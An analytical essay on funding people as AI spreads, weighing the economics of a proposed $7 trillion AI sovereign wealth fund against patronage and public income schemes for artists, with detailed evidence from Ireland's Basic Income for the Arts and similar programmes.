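Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion at current share prices. Paying out 5% would give each of 340 million people about $1,030 a year. At a more cautious 4%, which leaves more room for inflation and bad years, the sum is

$$\frac{0.04 \times \$7\ \text{trillion}}{340\ \text{million}} \approx \$820$$

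Paying everyone $12,000 would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At 4%, that would require a fund of $102 trillion, or $300,000 per person, which is more than fourteen times the size of Sanders's fund.

| Fund | Value per person | 4% of that, per year |
|---|---|---|
| US government stake of 2% in one $3 trillion company | $176 | $7 |
| Sanders's fund | $20,600 | $820 |
| Alaska's fund | $120,000 | $4,800 |
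| Fund needed for $12,000 a year | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Norway's fund | $390,000 | $15,600 |

The 2% stake example comes from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), and the Norwegian figure comes from Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). Norway shows that a country can accumulate this much, but it took a small population, a great deal of oil and more than three decades. Norway also spends the money through the state budget rather than sending people cheques.

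If Sanders's fund grew by 10% a year after payouts, it would reach $102 trillion in 28 years. Growth that fast for that long would probably mean machines had taken over much of production, so the fund would be large when wages were failing, as the insurance argument requires. But someone who lost a job to AI in the first few years would get $820.

Even the $820 may be optimistic, because a fund needs cash to pay people. Roll Call reports that Sanders's fund could not sell its stock and that he expects the money to come from dividends, though he admits that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Cameron points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and that a 5% payout is about ten times their typical dividend. If the companies paid 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or roughly $100 per person.

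Selling 4% of its shares each year would raise the cash, but the fund's stake and voting power would shrink from 50% to 25% in 17 years. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares either to regulate the companies or to pay the public, but cannot keep doing both. The fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest in the growth that the fund is supposed to profit from. A Meade-style fund, which isn't meant to control companies, could sell some shares whenever it needed cash.

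### Risk and control

Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares the present boom with those in canals, railways and internet companies, all of which ended in crashes. Sanders's office says that if share prices fall, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half the companies' shares and bear half of any loss. If prices halved, the $820 would become $410.

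The usual remedy is to diversify. Norway's fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world. An American fund could gradually exchange its AI shares for others, or collect shares from all large companies from the start, as in a 2025 proposal by Garman that Growiec and colleagues describe. A broader fund is safer but gives less insurance against AI in particular, because it would gain less if a handful of AI companies captured most of the income.

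A government that owns part of a company also has a reason to regulate it gently. In the summer of 2026, Smillie reports, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models under pressure from the Trump administration and went ahead after getting approval. Those talks took place in the same weeks as the reports about a 5% stake. If the government had owned that stake, officials would have been deciding whether to delay a product that made money for the Treasury.

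Taxing profits arguably creates this conflict too. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury already gains about 21 cents from each extra dollar of taxable profit. That gives the government an interest in company profits generally, but a stake in OpenAI gives it an interest in OpenAI beating its rivals. Holding an equal share of every competitor would remove that bias, but a common owner may prefer that its companies not compete too hard. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies and makes it publish its votes every quarter, but higher profits across the industry would still mean larger payments to the public.

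Sanders wants the public to own shares largely so that it can slow AI down. Cameron asks why the government should not just pass regulations, which apply equally to companies it owns no shares in. That objection seems right if the aim is safety. Owning shares makes more sense as a way to distribute income, and non-voting shares would be enough for that.

### Confiscation and insurance

Taking half of a company without paying for it looks like expropriation. Sanders's bill justifies this with a version of the inheritance argument for UBI. It calls AI a public resource that derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, code and research, and says the public should share in the wealth. Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain why the public's share should be 50% rather than 10% or 90%. The bill also has the same problem with national borders as the case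 for UBI, since the fund would pay only people in the United States.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that the levy would dilute the retirement savings of the ordinary Americans it is meant to help. The distribution of stock suggests that most of them would gain more than they lose. If AI shares are spread like other public stock, the bottom half of households owns about $1 of every $100. They would lose 50 cents and gain an equal claim on the fund worth $25. The next 40% of households would lose $3 and gain $20. These figures probably leave out much of what people hold through pension plans, so middle-income savers would lose somewhat more, but the gap between $3 and $20 is wide.

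The bill's legality is less certain. The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality, but does not say on what grounds. The obvious one is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and taxes need no compensation, so a court would have to decide whether an order to hand over half a company's stock is really a tax.

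Investors would also react, because whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. To raise $1 billion from investors, a company would have to give away another $1 billion or so in stock. It could borrow instead, but start-ups without profits usually can't borrow much. This recurring charge makes the levy different from the one-time levies on existing wealth that economists often favour because nobody can avoid them by working or investing less.

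*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which companies give a public fund 1% to 5% of their equity when they accept major public research grants, computing power or government contracts. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the offer. The fund would be small because companies have to agree to contribute. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, it would hold about $700 billion and could pay each person $82 a year.

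Small voluntary stakes also raise the suspicion that the companies want favorable treatment from the government. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Giving up 5% of its stock could benefit a company if it made the government reluctant to restrict its products or let it fail. This worry applies less to Sanders's plan, because no company would give up half its stock and most of its independence for a friendlier regulator. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out failing AI companies, but a later Congress could still use other money to do so, and 340 million people receiving annual payments from these companies might well want it to.

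## The case for patronage of the arts

Supporters of patronage care about how people would spend their time as well as how they would meet their basic needs. They argue that once machines produce the necessities, people should be free to make art, and that society should support them while they do.

### Machines for the useful things

The playwright Oscar Wilde made this argument in an 1891 essay, later republished as *The Soul of Man* (Wilde, 1900). Wilde imagines a machine that does the work of five hundred men. Its owner keeps everything it produces, and the five hundred men lose their jobs and go hungry. If everyone owned the machine, everyone would gain. Wilde therefore wanted the community to run the machines and distribute the necessities, while individuals made beautiful things. He thought the aim of life was "cultivated leisure" rather than labour, so people would also be free to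 read or simply look at the world.

As evidence, Wilde lists writers with private means, including Byron, Shelley and Baudelaire, and claims that none of them ever did a day's work for hire. He exaggerates, since Baudelaire translated Edgar Allan Poe for money, but inherited wealth gave several of them time that few other people had.

Wilde would have disliked most actual patronage. He wrote that an artist who tries to supply what other people want "ceases to be an artist", which rules out commissions as well as sales. He also warned artists against living with princes, popes or the public. The poet Tasso was confined to a madman's cell in Ferrara, and the goldsmith Cellini went to prison under a pope. Wilde wanted security for everyone, with nobody choosing who deserved it.

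The philosopher Bertrand Russell turned a similar idea into a scheme in *Proposed Roads to Freedom* (1918). Everyone would receive a small income, enough for necessities, whether they worked or not. People willing to do work that the community recognised as useful would receive more. An artist could live on the small income, which Russell called a "vagabond's wage", or work half the usual hours for less pay and paint the rest of the time. Russell didn't mind if artists stayed fairly poor, because he thought some hardship would put off people with only a mild interest in art.

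Russell particularly opposed letting a committee of eminent artists license younger ones. Young artists would have to please their elders until they were old enough to join the committee, and Russell expected the most original to fail. He also favored free education up to age 21 for anyone who wanted it. Many bad painters would take advantage, but he thought this would waste much less than supporting the idle rich.

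Russell meant the vagabond's wage to be a modest sum that a few people would accept for the sake of freedom. Like any basic income, it would probably have to be higher if machines did nearly all the useful work.

A basic income would provide most of what Wilde and Russell wanted for a poet, who needs little besides time. But a sculptor needs bronze, and a composer may need eighty musicians for a week. Patronage can pay for these, and it shows artists that somebody wants their work.

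Some evidence suggests that people value the act of making things. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent. About 81% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and 92% were willing to pay something to design one rather than skip the task. The chance of a bonus was part of the appeal, but 71.5% would also pay for a personal link to the finished game, which earned them nothing.

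### Why art seldom pays

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) why orchestras and theatres keep running short of money even as countries get richer. Suppose a factory worker makes ten lamps a day and earns $100, so each lamp costs $10 in wages. Four musicians each need a day to rehearse and perform a quartet, and each also wants $100. The concert costs $400 in wages, or $10 for each of 40 listeners.

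Then better machines let the worker make 50 lamps a day, and the daily wage rises to $500. A lamp still costs $10 in wages. The quartet's concert still takes four musicians a day of work, but musicians who could earn $500 in a factory are less willing to play for $100. If they also get $500, the concert costs $2,000 and each ticket $50. A ticket now costs as much as five lamps, up from one.

Economists call this the cost disease. Society can still afford concerts, since a day's wage buys ten tickets in both cases. But concerts have become expensive compared with machine-made goods, so audiences may spend their money on other things. Ensembles that want to keep tickets cheap need donations or subsidies. Recordings largely avoid the problem because one performance can reach millions of people, but those millions can all choose the same few performers, which leaves less income for other performers.

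The cost disease depends on musicians having better-paid alternatives. If the lamp factory no longer hires anyone, musicians have no $500 job to turn down. Concerts could then become cheaper again, but largely because musicians would be poor.

Hans Abbing, a Dutch economist and artist, argues in *Why Are Artists Poor?* (2002) that more funding does little to raise artists' incomes. Many people want to be artists so much that they accept low pay, and many overestimate their chances of success. When a subsidy makes it a little easier to live as an artist, more people try to become one.

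Suppose a city's 1,000 artists sell $15 million worth of art a year. They earn $15,000 each, which is just enough to keep them from giving up. The city then adds $5 million a year in grants, and the average rises to $20,000. This attracts newcomers until the city has 1,333 artists and the average is back at $15,000.

Whether the subsidy has failed depends on its purpose. It has not given artists a better living, but it has produced 333 more artists, which would please anyone who wants more people to make art. Newcomers cannot dilute a basic income in the same way, because they already received it before becoming artists. They would still compete for the $15 million in sales, and there would probably be many more of them if other jobs were scarce.

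### What patrons get and what artists give up

Some patrons have kept artists in their households. In 1761 the composer Joseph Haydn signed a contract to work for the Esterházys, a family of Hungarian princes, for 400 florins a year. He had to wear a uniform, report daily for orders and compose whatever music the prince wanted. He could not give copies to anyone else or write for other people without permission, so the prince got music that no rival court could perform. In exchange, Haydn got a steady living and an orchestra to experiment with.

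A commission gives the patron control over one work rather than the artist's whole life. Domenico Ghirlandaio's 1485 contract to paint an altarpiece for a Florentine orphanage set a price of 115 florins and a deadline of thirty months, and required ultramarine blue worth about four florins an ounce. An artist working on commission gives up some choice of subject and materials, and has to find another patron when the work is done. Collectors still pay in advance for expensive projects. *Kyle Chayka on Patreon and New Artistic Funding Models* (2020) mentions Bill Bell, who helped to fund Jeff Koons's sculpture *Play-Doh*.

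When donors give through a foundation, a panel usually chooses which artists to fund. Donors get a good name and often a tax deduction, and Chayka thinks the richest use the arts to launder their reputations. Artists spend time on applications, many of which fail, and those who succeed usually have to apply again when the grant runs out.

Crowd patronage replaces the rich donor with many small ones. On Patreon, a platform launched in 2013, supporters pledge money each month or for each new work, and in return get rewards such as early releases or behind-the-scenes videos. Researchers from the University of Sussex and two other institutions interviewed musicians and visual artists who use it. *Subscription platforms proving vital for musicians affected by streaming and copyright theft* (Welstead, 2024) reports that the artists felt freer than when they had relied on commissions, but some worried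 that close contact with fans was turning them into crowd-pleasers. They also had to act as their own agents and promoters.

An artist with a thousand fans doesn't depend much on any one of them. Chayka notes that losing a few followers matters less to an artist than offending the Medici, the Florentine banking family who supported Michelangelo, would have. The platform has more power over the artist than any single fan does. Patreon, for example, had raised its commission to as much as 12% by 2020 and had suspended or banned some creators of explicit work.

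Crowd patronage is also very unequal. In 2020 the political podcast Chapo Trap House had 34,700 patrons and took in at least $155,000 a month, while the New York gallery Postmasters had 40 patrons. Creators can hide their totals, so the full distribution is hard to measure. Welstead reports more than six million users and 200,000 artists in 2024, about 30 users per artist. Patreon processed just over $500 million in pledges in 2019, and even if all of that had gone to 200,000 artists, they would have averaged about $2,500 each that year. The typical artist surely gets less than the average, because a few get so much.

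### If everyone had a thousand patrons

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that a creator needs only 1,000 true fans who each pay $100 a year. That adds up to $100,000, or $88,000 after a 12% commission. Getting $100 a year from each fan is demanding, since Chapo Trap House's patrons paid an average of about $54. This model could support a few thousand artists, but not a whole society.

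If every adult had 1,000 patrons, the average adult would also have to be a patron of 1,000 other people. Everyone would receive $100,000 on average and pay out $100,000. If an adult has income *y* from other sources and both receives and gives *p* in patronage, then

$$\text{money left for food and rent} = y + p - p = y$$

With no other income, nothing is left. With a 12% commission, the average adult would lose $12,000 a year.

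People can pay for each other's songs with what they earn from their own, and that money keeps circulating among them. But the money they spend on food and rent goes to whoever owns the farms and buildings, and it comes back only if those owners buy art, spend it on something else that people provide, or pay taxes.

In the earlier example of the town where a few families own the machines, those families could spend $12,000 per resident on their neighbours' art instead of paying it in tax. But they would have to want that much art. They could also spend the whole sum on a few favourite artists, or stop buying art altogether.

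Patronage works better as an addition to a basic income. Suppose every adult receives $12,000 a year and pledges a tenth of it, $1,200, to artists. The amount each artist gets depends on how many artists there are.

| Share of adults who are artists | Patronage per artist | Artist's total after own pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $120,000 | $130,800 |
| 5% | $24,000 | $34,800 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $16,800 |
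| 100% | $1,200 | $12,000 |

People who are not artists keep $10,800. If one adult in twenty is an artist, patronage roughly triples the average artist's income. If every adult is an artist, the average stays at $12,000. Each artist would receive the average only if patrons spread their pledges evenly, which they don't on Patreon.

### Whether people will pay for the human hand

Patrons who can get pictures, songs and stories from a machine will support artists only if they care that a person made the work, or if they like the artist's work better.

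In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that knowing AI was involved moderately reduced how meaningful people found a picture, with smaller effects on their emotional response and on what they perceived. The size of the bias varied with age, so it may change from one generation to the next. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports that people also judge creative writing more harshly when they believe AI wrote it, and that this bias is hard to shift.

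In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of them believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that it was by ChatGPT. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, which puts their average at roughly the 39th percentile of the other group.

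Halfway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. The two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents on average. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made almost no difference to the offers. However, the readers had read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it.

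The computer games in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are a tougher test because human designers competed with an AI. The humans had three rounds of changes and could play their game between rounds, while the AI got one attempt and could not test anything. Players could then spend up to $1 to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's.

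Across the studies, the AI led by 6.8 cents when players did not know who had designed a game and by 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within chance. It also made no difference whether players knew that their money would go to the human designer. Yet before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers had expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

This result weakens the hope that a "made by humans" label will protect artists, but it is a limited test of patronage. The players chose among one-minute games by anonymous strangers, and AI had written the code for every game. Conlon and Schwardmann think people might prefer human work more strongly if they knew the person who made it, and they are unsure whether the results apply to markets with stars, such as music and books.

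Crowdfunding is closer to patronage, since backers pay for a project before it exists and have to trust its creator. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compare AI-related projects with others before and after the change, and estimate that disclosure reduced the money raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. These estimates assume that both kinds of project would otherwise have followed the same trend, so a general turn against AI in those years could explain part of the drop.

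Backers may have been judging the creator's skill rather than defending human art. In follow-up experiments, people were less willing to pledge when creators used more AI because they thought those creators were less competent. Creators who described their use of AI credibly and in detail lost less support. If backers mainly want evidence of skill, their resistance could fade as AI becomes an ordinary tool.

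Even people who firmly prefer human work may not be able to act on that preference. In an online test by the blog Astral Codex Ten, 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated, and the median score was 60%. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. This was equally true of AI-generated favourites. Among the people most hostile to AI art, more than a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made.

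Someone who sells AI pictures as handmade could therefore charge the extra that people will pay for human work. Patronage offers some protection, because a patron who follows one artist for years, or watches a musician play, has better evidence of who is doing the work than someone who buys a picture online.

### Artists' earnings since generative AI

Artists report losing work, but the evidence on their incomes is mixed. In a survey of the UK's Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' incomes rose 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). They may have replaced the lost jobs with others. However, only about a fifth of members replied, and photographers who have left the profession would not be on the membership list.

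Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but fell for part-timers, and more illustrators are also taking other jobs, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). Hyperallergic's *Debt Plagues Artists Regardless of Career Stage, Survey Finds* describes a survey of more than 1,000 artists, in which 45% earned less from their art in 2025 than the year before and 56% were in debt. Artists' incomes rise and fall every year, so this is weak evidence about AI's effect on them.

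US wage statistics show little damage to artists' pay from AI up to 2024. Gallup compared arts occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Dancers and actors scored low, at about 0.04 and 0.18, because their work depends on being physically present. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations followed much the same path as in the others. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) also finds that artists' tasks were changing more than their pay, but leaves open what happens later. Makridis has an affiliation with Gallup, so the two results may not be independent. The standard US statistics on wages by occupation also leave out the self-employed, who include many artists. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024.

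The clearest sign of harm comes from Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga-style art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied artists there who did not adopt AI as a main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators posted significantly fewer pictures, and their work received less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one image to the next. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as those from Pokémon, cut back the most and also branched out into other characters. The study measures uploads rather than income, but fewer posts and less attention would make it harder for artists to find patrons.

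UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, projects that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028, as UN News reports in *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Like any forecast of AI's effects, this could be well off in either direction. If the losses fall mainly on part-timers and beginners, as seems possible from the illustrators' figures, artists will need support most at the start of their careers, when patrons have the least reason to choose them.

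## What happened when governments and foundations paid artists

Governments that pay artists have to choose among them and defend the choice to taxpayers. Over the past ninety years, they have hired artists by the week, bought their work, let other artists pick the recipients, and drawn names by lottery.

### A weekly wage

In 1935 the United States set up the Federal Art Project as part of the Works Progress Administration, the agency that gave unemployed people public jobs during the Depression. The project selected artists mainly by financial need. Most had to qualify for public relief, and supervisors then graded them by skill. An artist in New York earned about $24 a week. Muralists and teachers worked set hours, while easel painters could work in their own studios but had to hand in a picture every few weeks. The government owned everything the artists made.

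At its peak the Federal Art Project employed more than 5,000 people. Over eight years its artists produced roughly 2,500 murals, 100,000 easel paintings and 18,000 sculptures, and taught free classes in about a hundred community art centres. Jackson Pollock, Lee Krasner and Mark Rothko were on the payroll long before collectors wanted their work. The project's director, Holger Cahill, didn't claim he could spot such artists early. He thought good art grew out of a broad movement that included many ordinary artists, which is a reason to hire by need and find out later who is talented.

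The jobs were never secure. When the agency cut staff in late 1936, artists occupied the project's New York office and police arrested 219 of them. From 1939, Congress required workers to leave after 18 consecutive months. Congress had funded the project to relieve unemployment, so it withdrew its support once the war created plenty of other jobs. The government closed the project in 1943, and officials sold a stock of New York canvases as scrap, by the pound.

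Creatives Rebuild New York, a recent temporary initiative in New York State funded by foundations, used the same method on better terms. It placed artists with community organisations on $65,000 a year plus benefits, according to NASAA, the association of US state arts agencies. It also gave other artists $1,000 a month with no duties, so one salary would have paid for five of these grants.

### Buying the work

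In 1949 the Netherlands began a scheme, later known as the BKR (from the Dutch for "visual artists' arrangement"), under which municipalities bought art from professional artists who could not live on their sales. Committees judged whether the work was good enough, but the artist's need determined how much the municipality bought.

The scheme had a few hundred participants around 1960 and well over 3,000 by the early 1980s. Art schools were producing more graduates, and anyone who passed the tests could join, so the budget grew with the number of artists. The state's stock of art grew too. If 3,000 artists each hand over ten works a year, the state acquires 30,000 works annually. Town halls, schools and hospitals borrowed some of them, but many stayed in storage. The government tightened the rules and ended the scheme in 1987. In the 1990s, the state gave much of its stock to the institutions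 that had borrowed it or returned it to the artists.

The BKR bought art mostly because the artist was short of money rather than because somebody wanted the work, so unsold art piled up in public warehouses instead of private studios. The growth in numbers also fits Hans Abbing's argument that subsidies attract more artists, although art schools were expanding too, which makes it hard to say how much the BKR contributed. In 1999 the Netherlands introduced a second scheme that required no art in return. Artists could get 70% of ordinary social assistance for up to four years out of ten, until the government abolished that scheme too in 2012.

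### Letting artists choose artists

Norway introduced a guaranteed income for artists in the late 1970s, after a national campaign by artists' organisations. Committees drawn from these organisations assessed the candidates, and successful candidates could keep the income until they retired. The payment shrank as their other income rose, so it worked like a negative income tax for a few hundred chosen artists.

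Because these awards last so long, places rarely open up. If 500 artists each hold a place for 25 years, only 20 places become free each year, and a young artist competes with everyone who missed out before. Bertrand Russell's worry about committees of eminent artists also applies. In the 2010s Norway moved to stipends that last up to ten years. Sweden, which had guaranteed an income to about 150 artists, stopped admitting new ones in 2010.

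Giving a few hundred artists financial security did little for the profession as a whole. The Norwegian sociologist Per Mangset and colleagues wrote in 2018 that artists' average income from art was low and falling, while the number of artists kept growing.

### Ireland's lottery

Ireland also uses peer selection. Members of Aosdána, a state-supported association of artists, elect new members, who can receive a stipend. But the government chose recipients of its Basic Income for the Arts by lottery. A taskforce on the arts' recovery from the pandemic had made the idea its first recommendation, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot*. More than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022, and officials judged over 8,200 of them eligible as artists or creative arts workers, such as stage designers. They then drew 2,000 names for the payment and about 1,000 for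 a control group.

The recipients got €325 a week from August 2022 to February 2026. They didn't have to produce art or anything else in return. Despite its name, this was a guaranteed income, not a universal one. It counted as self-employment earnings, so recipients paid tax on it and could lose welfare benefits. Each year, members of the control group got €650 for completing two surveys.

In October 2023, 62% of recipients and 74% of the control group had recently felt depressed or downhearted. *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024) estimates that the money accounted for only 6 points of this 12-point gap. It compares how much each group had changed since the first survey, when recipients were presumably already doing better. That survey took place in October 2022, after recipients learned they had been selected, so the good news may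 explain part of the early gap.

Most effects were larger a year later, as figures in Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), a summary of the official two-year report, show.

| Recipients compared with the control group | October 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on their art practice | almost 8 more | 11 more |
| Of these, hours making work | 3.5 more | 5.3 more |
| Completed any new work in six months | 7.7 points more likely | 14 points more likely |
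| Number of works completed | 3.6 more | 3.9 more |
| Monthly spending on their practice | €550 more | €250 more |
| Felt depressed or downhearted | 6 points less likely | 15 points less likely |
| Felt anxious | over 8 points less likely | 16 points less likely |

The money also kept people in the arts. The share of the control group who had done no arts work for six months rose from 6% to 13.5% over two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. Over the same period, the share of recipients who could not afford at least two of eleven basic items, such as a warm waterproof coat or adequate heating, fell from more than 56% to almost 30%, which was still nearly twice the national rate.

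In the first year, recipients said they spent almost eight more hours a week on art and one more on leisure, but only 2.7 fewer in other jobs, which leaves about six hours unexplained. They reported no clear change in sleep, housework, care or exercise, though small cuts in each could account for the difference. Recipients may also have overstated their hours, since they knew the surveys would help decide whether the scheme continued.

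The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts* also reports that the payment did not affect what artists charged for commissions or how much unpaid arts work they did. Karl Widerquist argues that a basic income lets people refuse bad terms. The artists did cut back on jobs outside the arts, but within the arts they seem to have kept accepting the same terms, perhaps because they wanted the work itself.

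### Where the €1.39 comes from

Every €1 of public money spent on the pilot returned €1.39 to society, according to an analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics in the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. The analysts first calculated the net cost to the state, then added up the benefits. The scheme cost €114 million in their yearly table, although the headline figure is €105 million. The state got back €36 million in tax and saved more than €6 million on welfare, leaving a net cost of about €72 million.

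| Benefit, 2023 to 2025 | € million | Per €1 of net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income from art | 21.8 | €0.30 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 | −€0.27 |
| Extra tax on these changes in income | 0.9 | €0.01 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 | €0.24 |
| Recipients' wellbeing | 79.9 | €1.11 |
| Total | 100.4 | €1.39 |

Wellbeing makes up 80% of the benefits. Without it, the return on each euro would be 28 cents.

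The wellbeing figure is about €13,300 per recipient per year. Economists usually reach such figures by estimating how much extra income would raise people's life satisfaction by the same amount. British government guidance values a one-point rise on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction at about £13,000 a year in 2019 prices. The Irish recipients gained a little over half a point in the first year. At the British rate, that gain would be worth very roughly €10,000 today, and the scheme's benefits would still slightly exceed its costs. The scheme would break even if the wellbeing gains were worth 35% less than Alma Economics assumed.

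The number isn't absurd, but it is weak evidence for paying artists in particular, because money would probably make other people who struggle with their bills feel better too. The economist Michael Rushton makes this objection to all such schemes in *How should we evaluate guaranteed income for artists?* (2024). If the aim is to help people with little money, a payment to a few artists misses most of them. A scheme meant to support art should be judged by whether it led to good work that would not otherwise exist, and whether anyone enjoyed that work. The closest measure in the Irish analysis is the value to audiences, which is 24 cents per euro. Rushton accepts, in reply to a reader who wanted artists to have room to fail, that the best results might take many years to appear.

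The income figures are also hard to reconcile. The department says that recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, and received €100 less in welfare. In *What happens when you give artists free money?* (2026), Sanders and Piggott of King's College London conclude that recipients were about €120 a month better off before counting the grant. But the amounts in the table imply that they gained roughly €300 a month from art and lost €270 elsewhere, which would leave them worse off after the fall in welfare. That fall was partly automatic, because the grant counted as income when officials calculated benefits.

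Sanders and Piggott admire the trial, especially its low dropout rate, which they attribute to the generous payments for completing surveys. (Their article gives the grant as €325 a month, but it was €325 a week.) They regret that the researchers did not measure homelessness, formal education, use of health services or involvement in crime, all of which are closely linked to poverty. They also point out that the state was paying people based on their choice of career. A permanent scheme may lead more people to become artists, and the money might do less for them than it did for the artists in the pilot.

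The comparison may also make the payment look more effective than it was. The 2,000 recipients were about a quarter of all eligible applicants. If their extra work took audiences and jobs from other artists, the control group would have done worse because of the scheme.

### The permanent scheme

The Irish government consulted the public before deciding what should follow the pilot. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Public consultation confirms overwhelming support for making Basic Income for the Arts* reports more than 17,000 responses, 97% of them in favour of a permanent scheme. Respondents chose to take part, and more than half were artists or arts organisations, so this figure is a poor guide to Irish opinion. The answers on how to select recipients are more informative, with about 47% favouring economic need, 37.5% track record or artistic merit, and only 14% a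 lottery.

The government kept the lottery anyway. Another 2,000 artists get €325 a week for three years, followed by three months of tapering payments, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026). They then cannot take part in the next three-year round. A lottery avoids the financial checks required to choose artists by need and the juries required to choose them by merit, but officials still have to decide who may enter.

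That decision has caused most of the trouble. More than 10,000 people applied. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that the department had selected 1,247 by 4 December 2026. Of the 166 applicants who appealed after officials ruled them ineligible, 150 had lost and 16 were still waiting. The department will not fill the remaining places until it has settled every appeal. Rejected artists say the decisions were baffling and lacked clear reasons, and some say the criteria are stricter than in the pilot. *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes applicants who called the process "prejudicial" and "maddening". *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026) notes that the first 780 applicants did not hear until mid-October, eight months after the announcement.

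Artists also fear for their privacy because EU rules will require the publication of recipients' personal public service numbers, which the state uses for tax and welfare (The Irish Times, *Artists fear data protection risk due to new rules around basic income*, July 2026). Joe Cooney, a member of parliament for County Clare, worries that a random draw could disadvantage rural counties (Flynn, *Cooney presses Minister on protecting Clare’s creative community*, 2026). A fair draw favours no county on average, but one with few entrants can get much less than its share by chance. If a fifth of entrants win, a county with 20 entrants would get four places on average, but about 7% of the time it would get one or none.

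Baker, a member of the campaign group Basic Income Ireland, concludes that the "permanent" programme is as temporary for each recipient as the pilot was, and more bureaucratic. PRAXIS, the Irish artists' union, wants all eligible artists to be paid indefinitely. Paying 8,200 people would cost about €139 million a year before any of it is recovered through tax, compared with €34 million for 2,000.

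### New York's weighted lottery

Creatives Rebuild New York paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months from mid-2022. It chose them by a weighted draw, which Noonan and Woronkowicz (2025) describe in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*. Applicants could enter if their household income fell short of local living costs, and those from groups the organisers wanted to favour, such as disabled artists, carers and people of colour, were entered more than once. The algorithm also guaranteed every county at least one artist, which would have met Cooney's objection.

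The evaluation tests a theory by the economist David Throsby, who proposed that artists take other jobs mainly to pay for time to make art. Consider an artist with 45 working hours a week who earns $25 an hour in a café and $10 an hour from painting, and needs $900 a week. With *n* hours in the café,

$$25n + 10(45 - n) = 900$$

so the artist spends 30 hours in the café and 15 painting. A grant of $1,000 a month is about $230 a week, which lowers the amount the artist has to earn to $670. Café work then falls to about 15 hours and painting doubles to about 30. Total earnings fall, but the artist gets more of the work that matters.

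The real artists changed their hours in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The 2026 version of *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* estimates that recipients did 3.9 more hours of art a week and 2.4 fewer hours of work outside the arts. They evidently did not use the whole grant to free up time. Many were behind on bills. WashU Brown School's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation* describes another study of the programme, which found less debt, greater financial stability and more artistic output.

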